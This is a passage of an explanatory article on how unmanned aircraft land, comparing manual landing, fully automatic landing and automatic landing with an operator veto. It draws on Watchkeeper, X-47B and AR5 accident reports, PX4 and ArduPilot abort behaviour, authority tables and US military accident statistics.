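# Automatic landing with an operator veto in unmanned aircraft, compared with manual and fully automatic landing

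## How unmanned aircraft land and who can be in charge

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. The operator, a person at a control station, either flies it by remote control or supervises a computer that flies it. Some laws call this person the remote pilot. European Union law calls the company or service that runs the flights the "UAS operator", but "operating organisation" is less easily confused with the operator.

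Unmanned aircraft can land in three ways, which differ in how much control the operator has. In a manual landing, the operator steers the aircraft to the ground. In a fully automatic landing, an onboard system flies the aircraft down and no human can interrupt it. In an automatic landing with veto, the system also flies the aircraft down, unless the operator stops the landing. The veto lets the operator stop a landing that the system is getting wrong, but the operator may also mistakenly disrupt one that it is getting right.

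### One landing, step by step

Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance aircraft, is a convenient example because several accident investigations describe it in detail. It is 6.5 metres long, has a wingspan of nearly 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms. It lands itself on runways or prepared strips. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), which followed a crash in November 2015, lists the equipment it uses to land automatically.

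A landing begins when the aircraft leaves its route or holding pattern and joins the approach. Usually it flies parallel to the runway, in the direction opposite to the landing, and then turns back to line up. At this stage the flight computer needs to know the aircraft's position, height, heading and airspeed, but not very precisely. A satellite navigation receiver supplies position. Gyroscopes and accelerometers, which form an inertial navigation system, track the aircraft's movements between satellite fixes. Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes, measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Watchkeeper carries two combined satellite and inertial units and two pitot systems. If both navigation units fail, the computer works out the aircraft's position from the range and bearing of the radio link to the ground. If satellite navigation and the link both fail, it uses dead reckoning,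 estimating the present position from the last good one.

Once in line with the runway, the aircraft descends on a fixed slope towards a touchdown point. At 30 metres per second on a slope of four degrees, it loses about two metres of height every second, so from 100 metres up it has a little under fifty seconds left. An error of twenty metres to one side is harmless a mile out, but near touchdown it can put the wheels on the grass. Watchkeeper therefore uses a radar beside the runway and a pair of beacons, one on the ground and one on the aircraft, to supply its position, which is sent to the flight computer over the radio data link. During the landing, this link carries both the operator's commands and some of the measurements that the automatic system steers by.

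Just above the runway, the aircraft flares, raising its nose to slow the descent. An aircraft that flares too high floats along the runway and loses speed, and one that flares too low lands hard. The computer needs to know the height above the runway surface to within a metre or so. Ordinary satellite navigation is not that accurate, so designers add a radar or laser altimeter, or track the aircraft from the ground. In a crosswind, the aircraft stays on the centreline by pointing its nose partly into the wind, which pilots call crabbing, and it must swing the nose back into line before the wheels touch. Watchkeeper's display shows these steps as "semi-flare" and "de-crab", according to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, in which Lynch, Banks and colleagues studied a Watchkeeper crash of June 2018 for lessons about remotely controlled ships.

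An automatic landing system has to detect when the wheels touch the ground because the correct control actions change at that moment. Lowering the nose, which is correct on the runway, would be disastrous in the air. The system can detect contact falsely or miss it. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* recounts how, in October 2014, a Watchkeeper registered a landing while it was still on final approach and pitched into the ground. In the 2018 crash, the wheels touched the runway but the system did not sense it. Watchkeeper allows a set window for detecting contact. If the system detects none in that time, it breaks off the landing and the aircraft climbs away to try again.

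The last stage of landing is stopping. After touchdown, Watchkeeper enters a phase labeled "free roll" on its display and steers with its nose wheel. It has no wheel brakes, so it stops with a hook and arresting gear, while other aircraft brake. Small multirotor aircraft skip much of this sequence because they can descend vertically, without a flare or roll. They can also hover while someone decides what to do, which an aircraft that relies on its wings for lift cannot do.

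### The three arrangements on the same runway

*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) presents the three arrangements as alternative modes for a single task. If an aircraft offers more than one of them, someone has to decide which is active at a given time.

In a manual landing, the control station displays all the measurements just described. The operator compares them with the video picture, works the controls to hold the slope, picks the moment to flare and straightens the nose. Operators fly the American Predator this way, with stick and rudder, as Olson and Wuennenberg note in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*. They point out that an operator on the ground also lacks the peripheral vision and the bodily sensation of the aircraft's movement that help a pilot on board.

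In a fully automatic landing, the operator has no task once the landing is under way and may not be watching. Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, give the example of a delivery drone that copes with gusts along its route, finds an obstacle-free patch of the customer's driveway and lands there without human help. They call such an aircraft autonomous, though they find no standard engineering definition of the word, and it has a separate meaning in law.

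Watchkeeper shows what an operator does in an automatic landing with veto. Before one approach in 2018, the first pilot located the button for aborting the landing. During the descent, this pilot read out each landing stage as it appeared on the display, while a second pilot watched for warnings and checked on the video that the runway was clear. The onboard computer has full authority over Watchkeeper's flying controls. The pilots can only send it commands, including one to abort the landing, and cannot land the aircraft by hand.

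Saget and colleagues use "veto" to mean that the operator disconnects the autopilot and then lands the aircraft personally. The operator has to be able to fly the aircraft from whatever height, speed and attitude it had at disconnection. This is more demanding than a veto in the broader sense, which is any command that stops what the system is doing or is about to do. A broader veto may take only a button press, with the system itself flying the climb that follows. The two versions call for different training and different control stations, and if a specification contains only the phrase "the operator has a veto", the buyer can't tell which version they will get.

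### Aborting, overriding, taking over and cutting the engine

Four distinct powers tend to end up under the heading of "human control" in a landing, and they have very different effects.

The operator can abort, or break off, the landing, and so can the system when one of its own checks fails. The aircraft then normally performs a go-around, in which it adds power, climbs away and flies another approach. An abort uses time and fuel, and the aircraft still has to land, but if it has enough height, speed and fuel, both the operator and the system get a second chance.

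An override prevents the system from aborting a landing by itself, even when an automatic check has failed. In effect, the operator vetoes the abort in advance. An operator might want an override when a faulty sensor repeatedly makes a healthy aircraft abort its landing until fuel runs short. However, the check then no longer protects the aircraft when the sensor is right.

In a takeover, the operator controls the aircraft directly in place of the system. The United Kingdom Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021) describes a successful one. In December 2020 both engines of this aircraft, which has a maximum take-off mass of 180 kilograms, stopped while it circled near Lydd Airport in Kent before landing. An external pilot, standing beside the runway with a separate radio controller, noticed the nose drop and the engine noise stop. The pilot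 began levelling the wings 17 seconds after the shutdown, switched out of the automatic mode 11 seconds later and landed the aircraft undamaged. A colleague in the control station supplied airspeeds. The first thing the crew in the control station noticed was that the aircraft was off its expected track, and none of them reported seeing or hearing an alarm. The rescue was possible because a trained pilot could see the aircraft and had a radio link to it that did not run through the control station. Watchkeeper has no equivalent arrangement, and Olson and Wuennenberg describe the manual control available on Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft, as limited.

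Cutting the engine is the most drastic of the four. It can keep a runaway aircraft on the ground from travelling further, but in the air it rules out a go-around and often cannot be reversed. The AR5's engines, for example, need an external starter, so they cannot restart in flight. The AR5 incident also shows that the command is a hazard even when nobody uses it. The autopilot received the ignition setting 50 times a second, and one value above a threshold was enough to stop both engines. The AAIB found that a data error on board had probably produced such a value.

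In the 2018 Watchkeeper crash, an automatic abort, a manual abort and an engine cut followed one another within about six seconds. The system detected no ground contact, so it aborted the landing and the aircraft began to climb. The crew missed the alert and believed that the aircraft had landed beside the runway, because they had seen grass on the video. Four seconds after the automatic abort, the first pilot pressed the manual abort, which had no effect because a go-around was already in progress. Two seconds later the same pilot cut the engine, and the aircraft came down from 40 feet and hit a tree. The manual abort was harmless but the engine cut destroyed the aircraft, so letting pilots abort a landing is not in itself a reason to let them cut the engine on the same terms.

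### Consent, exception and silence

People often describe supervised machines as having a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase reassures without explaining what the person does. They find "on the loop", for a human who could intervene but need not, little better. They want designers to ask plainer questions, such as whether the machine acts unless someone stops it, or only when someone tells it to.

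Aviation has for decades distinguished management by consent from management by exception, terms that Olson and Wuennenberg take from a scheme by the researcher Billings. Under management by consent, the system works towards a general goal but does not act until the operator approves. The operator needs enough information and time to make a considered decision, and Olson and Wuennenberg cite research suggesting that both are hard to provide under time pressure. Under management by exception, the system performs every action unless the operator intervenes. Olson and Wuennenberg think this may be more demanding for the operator, who has to recognise what the system is doing, understand why, and have some way to stop it.

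One landing can use both consent and exception. At Lydd the operator loaded the waypoints and then had to select the automatic route mode before the approach could begin, which is consent. An automatic landing with veto runs by exception from there on. The system could require consent again lower down, say at 60 metres. However, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air to wait for the answer, so the designer has to choose what it does when no answer comes. If the operator does nothing, the aircraft goes around under consent but lands under exception.

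Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale for this distinction in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The scale's ten levels run from the human doing everything to the computer acting alone without having to report what it has done. Levels 5 to 7 are the relevant ones for a veto. In the wording reproduced by SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the computer at level 5 carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it allows "a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution", and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Manual landing without computer assistance belongs at level 1, and fully automatic landing at level 7 or above, depending on how much the system reports.

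Automatic landing with veto is closest to level 6, but matches it only loosely. On the scale, the veto period comes before the action, whereas a landing is already under way while the operator can veto it. The operator can still prevent the next irreversible step, above all the touchdown. The same idea appears in a table of control levels for unmanned ships that Lynch and colleagues reproduce from the industry body Maritime UK. At the "delegated" level, the vessel reports its planned action, the operator may object for a certain time, and then the vessel acts.

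The scale has limits as a guide. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was meant to counter the belief that a system is either automated or not, and was not meant as design advice in the original report. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale more fundamentally, because a single line of levels implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, when a designer could aim for a high degree of both. A landing veto lends this some support, because the system can do all the flying while a person keeps the power to stop it. But level 6 doesn't specify how long its "restricted time" is, so the operator could have two minutes to veto or only two seconds, which would leave very little control.

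At level 5 the system needs a signal from the operator before it acts, whereas at level 6 it acts unless it receives a signal to stop. A level 6 system therefore lands whether the operator has checked the approach and is content with it, is looking at the wrong screen, or has pressed the veto button while the radio link is down, because the onboard computer receives no signal in any of these cases. A lost link thus turns an automatic landing with veto into a fully automatic one. Some designs plan for this explicitly. When the AR5 loses contact, it can hold in a pattern while it tries to reconnect, and if that fails it can fly home and land by itself. An operating organisation that relies on such a fallback has to be satisfied with the system's landings when nobody can stop them.

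## Setting out who can stop whom at each stage of a landing

Whether anyone can stop an automatic landing depends on how far it has gone, how the operator has set up the system and whether the radio link still works. A designer or buyer can record this in an authority table, with one row for each stage of the landing. The columns show who commands the aircraft, who may abort, who may override an automatic abort, what happens if nobody acts, and what happens if the link fails.

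The first step in writing a table is to list everyone and everything that can change the course of the landing, including the onboard computer and people outside the control station, such as a pilot beside the runway. A new row should begin whenever one of them gains or loses a power, even if the aircraft is still flying the same slope. Each cell should describe an effect. "May abort" is too vague because the same button may make the aircraft climb at one stage and do nothing at the next. If the operator can also take over or cut the engine, those powers need their own columns.

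The last two columns have to be separate, because a computer that monitors the link can respond differently to a lost link and to an operator who presses nothing.

### Watchkeeper's stages

The Defence Safety Authority's inquiry into the 2015 crash gives enough detail about Watchkeeper to fill in such a table. The crew never moves the control surfaces directly. Each command goes first to a computer in the control station, which checks, for example, that the aircraft will clear the terrain and stay in its permitted airspace. The radio link then carries the command to the onboard flight computer, which accepts only valid commands and calculates how to move the ailerons, flaps and tail. The abort and engine-cut commands have physical keys, with duplicates in case one fails.

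The landing begins at the connect point, the last waypoint of the return route. There the aircraft lowers its flaps, slows from about 65 knots to about 55, switches on its two laser altimeters and moves onto a three-degree slope. The final approach point is at least 500 metres further on, on the runway centreline and at least 1,200 metres from touchdown. From there the computer gives priority to holding the slope. It switches off envelope protection, which normally keeps the aircraft within safe flight limits, and aborts the landing if the aircraft strays too far sideways or vertically. At the underrun point, between 2,000 and 500 metres from touchdown, the computer starts correcting its height estimate with the laser altimeters.

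At 7 metres above the runway, the aircraft performs the semi-flare, which halves the slope to 1.5 degrees, and then straightens its nose. At 1 metre, the computer starts checking for touchdown. The main wheels have no contact switch, so it infers touchdown from the aircraft's vertical acceleration and the pitching of its nose. If the aircraft bounces, the computer repeats the semi-flare, or aborts if the bounce is too fast. Once the computer determines that the aircraft is on the ground, it lowers the nose and idles the engine. The free roll begins a second later.

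| Stage | Who commands | Who may abort | Who may override an automatic abort | If nobody acts | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return route, before the connect point | Crew chooses the route, computer flies it | Crew, but the aircraft stays on its current route | Crew makes the settings now, for use during the landing | Aircraft flies on to the connect point | Aircraft follows its lost-link procedure |
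| Connect point to final approach point | Computer | Crew or computer; aircraft climbs to a go-around point | Crew, for some causes singly or for all at once | Landing continues | Computer aborts, then follows the lost-link procedure |
| Final approach point (at least 1,200 m out) to 7 m height | Computer | As above, and the computer now also enforces limits on deviation | As above | Landing continues | As above |
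| Semi-flare, 7 m to 1 m | Computer | Crew or computer | As above | Landing continues | As above |
| Touchdown-detection window, from 1 m | Computer | Crew or computer | Crew, but only Master Override suppresses the touchdown checks | Computer aborts unless the free roll begins within 2.8 seconds | As above |
| Free roll | Computer | Nobody; an abort command has no effect | No abort left to override | Arresting cable stops the aircraft | Aircraft rolls on to the cable |

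The table shows that the crew's abort key has three different effects, depending on the stage of the landing. Before the connect point, the aircraft continues along its route. Between the connect point and the free roll, the computer switches to its take-off mode and the aircraft climbs away. After that, the aircraft keeps rolling until the cable stops it. A training manual that says only that the key "aborts the landing" is therefore accurate only for the second stage.

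Watchkeeper's computer treats a lost link as a reason to abort, so losing the link need not leave the aircraft in a landing that nobody can stop. The aircraft climbs away and, if contact does not return, eventually flies to an emergency recovery location that the crew has chosen. It then has to land without a human veto, but only after a period in which the link might have recovered.

### Automatic aborts and the overrides that suppress them

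After an automatic abort, the control station displays the reason. The crew then decides whether to fly the same approach again or set an override for the next attempt. The inquiry lists twenty conditions that make the computer abort. Twelve have a specific override, which the crew can select without affecting the other checks, and eight do not.

| Kind of cause | Has a specific override | Has no specific override |
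|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy | Satellite and inertial position too inaccurate, horizontally or vertically; runway radar too inaccurate, horizontally or vertically | Failure of satellite and inertial navigation |
| Deviation from the approach | Too far to one side; too far above or below the slope; too close to the ground before the underrun point | Airspeed outside its limits; an envelope-protection manoeuvre before the final approach point |
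| Sensor fault or disagreement | One laser altimeter failed, or the two disagree; airborne beacon faulty | Laser altimeters contradict the satellite height during the semi-flare |
| Lost link or data | No communication with the control station; radar data too slow; radar data invalid | None |
| Touchdown | None | Bounce too fast; free roll not reached in time |
| Aircraft systems | None | Engine failure; switch from one side of the flight computer to the other |

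No simple rule determines which aborts the crew can override. They can override the limit on sideways deviation, for example, but not the one on airspeed. They can still make some of the aborts they can't override less likely. An aircraft may pick up too much speed as it descends to meet the slope, and planning a lower return route reduces that risk.

The crew sets specific overrides before the landing, but these overrides do not silence the warnings. If an overridden condition arises, the crew sees a message that the landing has aborted, even though the aircraft continues to land. Anyone who believes the message will wrongly expect the aircraft to climb.

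The names of two overrides are also swapped. One check aborts the landing if the aircraft strays above or below the slope, and another aborts it if the aircraft comes too close to the ground early in the approach. "Ground Proximity" overrides the first check and "Altitude Deviation" the second, so an operator who wants to suppress false ground warnings has to select "Altitude Deviation". The inquiry records this as a known problem. An authority table for a system like this one has to give both the label on the screen and the check that the setting suppresses.

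Master Override suppresses all twenty automatic aborts, including the eight that have no specific override, and leaves only the operator's abort working. In a briefing cited by the inquiry, the manufacturer, Thales, said the override is meant to ensure that the aircraft lands when a go-around might put lives at greater risk. The crew of the aircraft that crashed in November 2015 had selected it after two automatic aborts, so only the operator could abort the landing on the last approach.

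Master Override also affects how the computer detects touchdown. If the computer finds a fault or disagreement in the laser altimeters after the underrun point, it stops using both and opens the touchdown-detection window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in satellite height. An operator who selects Master Override therefore needs a second authority table with a different height in one row.

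Master Override also changes the link column. It suppresses the abort that a lost link would normally trigger, and the operator cannot send an abort without a link. If the link fails during such a landing, neither the crew nor the computer can stop it. The specific override for lost communication also suppresses that abort, but the other automatic checks keep working. In both cases, a setting the crew chose while the link was working turns an automatic landing with veto into a fully automatic one if the link then fails.

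### The X-47B, with a third party on the deck

Some landings involve people besides the crew in the control station. On an American aircraft carrier, a landing signal officer stands at the edge of the deck, judges each approach and can order the pilot to "wave off", or abort the landing and go around. The officer normally gives orders by radio and coloured lights, which an aircraft without a pilot cannot reliably follow. For the X-47B, an experimental unmanned jet, the Navy had to turn these orders into data. The programme connected the officer's equipment, the ship's control tower and its air traffic centre to the same digital network as the aircraft, according to NAVAIR's *Navy UCAS achieves milestone aboard Eisenhower*. The mission operator, who supervised the aircraft from one of the ship's ready rooms, also used that network.

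The X-47B first landed on a carrier, the USS George H.W. Bush, on 10 July 2013. *Talking to No One* (Tucker, 2013) describes the landing from the position of the officer on deck, Lieutenant Commander James Reynolds. The aircraft steered itself throughout. Reynolds took charge of the approach at a little over a mile, when the mission operator reported the aircraft inbound, and pressed the hand-held switch that works the deck lights. The switch also sent the aircraft what Reynolds called "the digital consent" to land. Without a signal, the X-47B would wave off at 200 feet above the water.

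At first the landing ran by consent, and once Reynolds had given permission it ran by exception. The aircraft's own checks, the mission operator and Reynolds could all trigger a wave-off until the last three and a half seconds. From then on, only Reynolds could, because the system blocked every other source, including the onboard checks.

The last seconds of an X-47B landing are therefore much like a Watchkeeper landing under Master Override, with every automatic abort suppressed and one human abort remaining. Watchkeeper's crew has to choose that arrangement, whereas the X-47B's designers built it into every carrier landing. They also gave the remaining abort to a specialist who watched the aircraft directly, while Watchkeeper's crew relies on a display and a video picture.

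On the first day, after two successful landings, the X-47B aborted a third approach by itself when an onboard subsystem failed, and diverted to an airfield in Virginia, according to Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B’s First Autonomous Carrier Landing* (2013). NAVAIR's *Navy X-47B Unmanned Combat Air System completes carrier tests* (2013) reports both "commanded and autonomous wave-offs" by X-47Bs in trials that November on another carrier.

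People in the programme described the mission operator's powers differently. In an interview preserved in *X-47B Heads For Final Tests*, a post on a pilots' forum, the programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, said that the operator "always has the ability" to direct the aircraft, and gave waving off as an example. According to Reynolds, the operator could not do this in the last three and a half seconds. Reynolds's account is more specific, and Engdahl may have been speaking loosely about the flight as a whole. But a mission operator who had heard only Engdahl's account might have relied on a power they no longer had. An authority table with a row for the final seconds would have shown whether the operator could still wave off.

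### What moving the sticks does in PX4 and ArduPilot

Many small unmanned aircraft run PX4 or ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots. Their operators often hold a radio controller with two sticks and are likely to move the sticks if they see a landing going wrong. The effect depends on the autopilot, the type of aircraft and the landing mode.

On a PX4 multirotor in Land mode, moving the sticks takes control away from the autopilot. By default the aircraft switches to Position mode, in which the operator flies it by hand, according to PX4's *Land Mode (Multicopter)*. The developers call this an override, although it is really a takeover. In version 1.18, the trigger is how fast the stick moves. Moving it through half its travel in about half a second is enough, but holding it still has no effect, however far over it is. An earlier PX4 manual describes a trigger based on how far the stick moves.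 An operator who eases the stick over slowly might therefore have gained control under the old rule but would not under the new one.

On an ArduPilot multirotor, the same stick movement shifts the aircraft sideways or turns it while the descent continues, according to ArduPilot's *Land Mode*. Raising the throttle, which an alarmed operator may well try, does nothing unless the setting that lets high throttle cancel the landing is enabled. Another setting makes the autopilot ignore the steering inputs as well. An operator who moves from PX4 to ArduPilot could therefore push a stick, see the aircraft respond and wrongly conclude that the automatic landing is over.

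PX4's rule for multirotors does not apply to its fixed-wing aircraft. *Land Mode (Fixed-Wing)* describes an emergency mode in which the aircraft circles down to whatever is below it. In this mode the sticks have no effect and the autopilot has no automatic abort. The operator can still leave the mode by using a switch to change the flight mode.

PX4's *Mission Mode (Fixed-Wing)* describes more options for the operator when a fixed-wing aircraft makes a planned landing on a runway or field. During the final approach, the operator can press a button at the control station to make the aircraft climb and circle above the landing point. If the operating organisation has enabled "nudging", the operator can also use the yaw stick to shift the approach left or right while the autopilot keeps flying. The organisation can choose which automatic aborts are active, such as one for a missing distance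 sensor reading. When the flare begins, PX4 freezes the approach path and disables the abort command for safety. The operator can then stop the landing only by switching to a manual mode and flying the aircraft, which the manual warns is risky. The flare therefore needs its own row, separate from the final approach.

ArduPilot's fixed-wing software lets the operator steer during an automatic landing without ending it. This "stick mixing" is on by default, according to ArduPilot's *AUTO Mode*, and ArduPilot's *Automatic Landing* suggests using it for small corrections in the flare while tuning a new aircraft. ArduPilot's *How to Abort an Autolanding* describes three ways to stop the landing. The operator can send a command from the control station or briefly push the throttle above 90 per cent. Either one makes the aircraft raise its nose by at least 10 degrees, apply take-off power and climb,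 by default to 30 metres. The operator can also change the flight mode, but then the operator, not the autopilot, has to fly the climb.

The operating organisation has to switch the abort function on before relying on it, and has to know which landing mode the aircraft is using. ArduPilot's *AUTOLAND Mode* describes a newer mode in which pushing the throttle forward does not abort the landing, although changing the flight mode still does. The two modes fly much the same final approach, so an operator watching from the ground may be unable to tell them apart.

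### Questions that expose a bad table

A reviewer should first look for any row in the table where two parties hold opposite powers at the same moment. PX4 can create this conflict on the runway. From the start of the flare, the operator's yaw stick controls the nose wheel directly. If the automatic wheel controller is also on, it steers back towards the planned path and ends up "fighting" the operator, as the developers put it. A sound table would assign the wheel to either the operator or the controller at each stage, or state which input takes priority. A similar conflict could arise on a carrier if the deck officer sent permission to land just as the mission operator ordered a wave-off.

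Some landings unavoidably include a stage at which nobody can abort. When PX4 lands a fixed-wing aircraft by parachute, for example, the operator can abort only until the parachute opens. Such a gap is acceptable if the designer chose it and the operator knows about it. Gaps that arise from a combination of circumstances are harder to find. Watchkeeper's ordinary table has no such gap before the free roll, and one appears only when the crew has selected Master Override and the link then fails. The reviewer therefore has to redraw the table for each override and check how a lost link would change it.

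Tables of who can stop whom at each stage often leave out the go-around, although crews still send commands during one. In the 2018 Watchkeeper crash, the crew's abort had no effect because the aircraft was already climbing away. In 2015, after the first automatic abort, the crew sent the landing command again to try to resume the approach, but the aircraft turned towards the start of its return route. A row for the go-around would show what each command does while another is in progress.

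The link-failure column also needs an entry for when the link returns. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* states that an aeroplane's automatic response to a lost radio signal continues after the signal returns, until the operator changes the flight mode. If the operator moved the mode switch during the outage, the aircraft enters the new mode as soon as the signal is back. An operator who moved the switch to try to regain control, and then forgot about it, could interrupt a landing that was going well. When PX4 detects a failure such as a lost link, it normally holds position for a set time before acting. During that time the operator has to change mode to take control, because moving the sticks does not work, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

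A table is valid only for one software version and set of settings, and should name both. PX4's change to the stick trigger would make an old table wrong even if nobody had altered the aircraft or the control station. The surest check is to test every cell in a simulator by pressing the button or cutting the link at that stage and seeing what the aircraft does. A table written from the manual is most likely to be wrong about what happens when several failures occur together, and PX4's developers provide a simulation for testing this.

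## Choosing between a human pilot and an automatic landing system

Accident records are the most direct evidence on whether people or computers land unmanned aircraft more safely. Most public records come from the American armed forces, which have used both methods for decades. The records usually show whether a person or an automatic system flew the landing, but seldom whether the crew could have stopped the system. They are therefore much more useful for choosing between manual and automatic landing than for deciding whether to give the operator a veto.

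### Why manual landing is difficult

External pilots, like the one who saved the AR5 at Lydd, routinely land some unmanned aircraft using a controller much like those for model aircraft. Pushing the stick to the right moves the aircraft to the pilot's right when it is flying away, but to the pilot's left when it is flying towards the pilot. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), considers this reversal probably the main reason why external pilots have trouble. If the aircraft passes the pilot before touching down, left and right swap back just above the ground. Even a person who has flown model aircraft since childhood can crash an expensive unmanned aircraft within seconds, according to Parush (2006), in *Human Errors in UAV Takeoff and Landing*.

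Better controls help only partly. Williams describes three experimental designs by Quigley, Goodrich and Beard. The first showed the aircraft from behind on a screen, which kept left and right consistent but made the pilot keep looking back and forth between screen and sky. In the second, the pilot tilted a small model and the aircraft copied its attitude. This gave the fastest response but did not remove the left-right reversal. The third used spoken commands such as "go north", which removed the reversal but were less reliable and less responsive.

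An operator in a control station sees the view from the aircraft's nose, so the controls never reverse, but the view is narrow. The landing camera on the Predator, an American surveillance and strike aircraft, covers only 30 degrees, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, an earlier FAA review (Williams, 2004). In a direct crosswind of 18 knots, an aircraft flying at 70 knots must point about 15 degrees away from its direction of travel, which puts the runway at the very edge of the picture if the camera faces straight ahead. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing landed Predators at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compared the view to "looking through a soda straw" in Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*. He added that a Predator returning with little fuel was so light that it handled like a paper aeroplane, and that Kandahar had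 no other runway nearby that faced into the wind.

The operator also cannot feel the aircraft move. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, describe the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, over Nevada in June 2016. The autopilot began a climb that the pilot did not expect. To take control quickly, the pilot selected "landing configuration", which switched off the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. The pilot then reduced power and returned to a checklist. The aircraft slowed towards a stall, and the pilot did not notice the audible or visual warning. A colleague pointed out the stall, but the pilot did not follow the recovery procedure and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. A pilot on board would have had other clues, such as changes in the sound of the air and the vibration of the engine.

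Signal delay is another difficulty. If a command and the returning picture take one second in total, an aircraft descending at two metres per second drops two metres before the operator sees the effect of a correction. An operator who keeps correcting in the meantime overcorrects, then has to correct the other way, and the aircraft begins to swing up and down, which pilots call pilot-induced oscillation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, delay was a leading contributor to Predator landing accidents when crews in the United States landed aircraft thousands of miles away by satellite. The Air Force largely solved the problem by stationing landing crews near the runway, where they could use a direct radio link. Delay also limits how late an operator can veto an automatic landing.

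*Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the Predator's first 30 Class A mishaps, the most serious category, which then meant damage of more than $1 million or a death. The landing accidents generally involved a bounce that damaged the landing gear and the sensor ball under the aircraft. Reports often mentioned oscillation and crews continuing a poor approach when they should have gone around. Like an operator with a veto, a pilot landing manually can abort but may fail to do so in time.

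All the landing accidents in the review happened in its last three years, 2004 to 2006, when the number of Predator crews more than doubled and new pilots arrived with less experience. The accident rate of manual landing therefore depends partly on which pilots an organisation recruits and how it trains them, so one group's rate may not predict the next group's.

### Accident shares for five aircraft

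Williams's 2004 review covers five American military aircraft, two of which landed automatically. External pilots landed the Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer, and a pilot in a control station landed the Predator. The Army's Shadow landed with an automatic system called TALS, and the Air Force's Global Hawk flew its whole mission, including the landing, from a plan loaded before take-off.

| Aircraft | Landing method | Accidents | Accidents involving human factors | Landing errors or landing-system failures |
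|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 15 (47%) | 7 pilot errors (22%) |
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 68 (28%) | 46 pilot errors (19%) |
| Predator | Pilot in control station | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 pilot error (8%) |
| Shadow | Automatic | 24 | 5 (21%) | 6 system failures (25%) |
| Global Hawk | Automatic | 3 | 1 (33%) | None identified |

All percentages in the table are shares of each aircraft's total accidents. The higher figures often quoted for landing errors, 47 per cent for the Hunter and 68 per cent for the Pioneer, are shares of only the accidents that involved human factors.

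The share of accidents involving human factors was less than half as large on the Shadow, which lands automatically, as on the Hunter, which a pilot lands. But failures of the Shadow's landing system caused about as large a share of its accidents as pilots' landing errors did on the Hunter, so automation replaced one cause of landing accidents with another.

The table gives landing errors as a share of accidents, so it cannot show which method was safer. If the Hunter's engines had failed more often, landing errors would have made up a smaller share of its accidents even if its landings had been no safer. Comparing the risks requires the number of landings, which Williams does not give.

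The underlying records were also poor. Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, examined 56 Army accidents from 1995 to early 2003 and found human error in 18, or 32 per cent. But 17 accidents had no determined cause, and excluding them raises the share to 46 per cent. The accident reports clearly identified only 17 of the aircraft as Hunters and 10 as Shadows, and described others only as a "drone" or "trainer". The paper gives no separate human-error figures for the two aircraft.

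### Accidents caused by automation

One Global Hawk accident began after a successful automatic landing at an alternate airfield. The crew commanded the aircraft to taxi, unaware that the mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots. The planning software assigned that speed, which was meant for descents, whenever two consecutive waypoints differed enough in height. Its developers had not foreseen that two waypoints on the ground could differ that much. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

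Two Shadows crashed in a single mission after the landing system failed on the first. The crew sent the crashed aircraft a command to stop its engine, but its antenna was damaged in the crash, so it never received the command. The control station's software kept the command active while it waited for an acknowledgement. When the same station took control of the second Shadow on its approach, that aircraft received the command, its engine stopped and it crashed too. Williams attributes the second crash partly to the crew, who had skipped checklist items, and partly to the display, which did not clearly show that the command was still active.

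In November 2000, a Navy Fire Scout unmanned helicopter crashed because its radar altimeter gave a false height. Ground handling had damaged the helicopter's antennas, and the altimeter showed 2 feet while it hovered at 500. When commanded to land, the helicopter descended 2 feet, and the control system registered a touchdown and shut down the engine.

In the Global Hawk and Fire Scout accidents, the software worked as designed, but in a situation its developers had not anticipated. A bad rule in the planning software can affect every aircraft that uses it until someone corrects the rule, whereas a pilot's bad flare damages one aircraft.

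A veto would have helped only if the crew had recognised the problem in time. The Global Hawk's crew did not know about the taxi speed. During a Shadow landing, the people in the control station could not see the aircraft and received no picture from it. They stopped the engine only after an observer outside told them it had touched down. Laboratory studies of how well people supervise automation are therefore relevant to automatic landing.

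### The dispute over Predator landings

By the late 2000s, the American services seemed to offer a natural comparison between manual and automatic landing. The Air Force landed its Predators manually, while the Army used automatic landing for the Shadow and the Sky Warrior, its own version of the Predator. Like Watchkeeper, the Army's aircraft relied on a radar beside the runway and aborted a landing if they strayed too far off the path.

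In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, criticized the Air Force for not fitting automatic landing to the Predator. According to Stars and Stripes, Young said that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had bought, while the Army had lost only "an insignificant fraction" of its own unmanned aircraft. The Register (2009) reported that news outlets gave different figures and that Young's staff then issued corrections.

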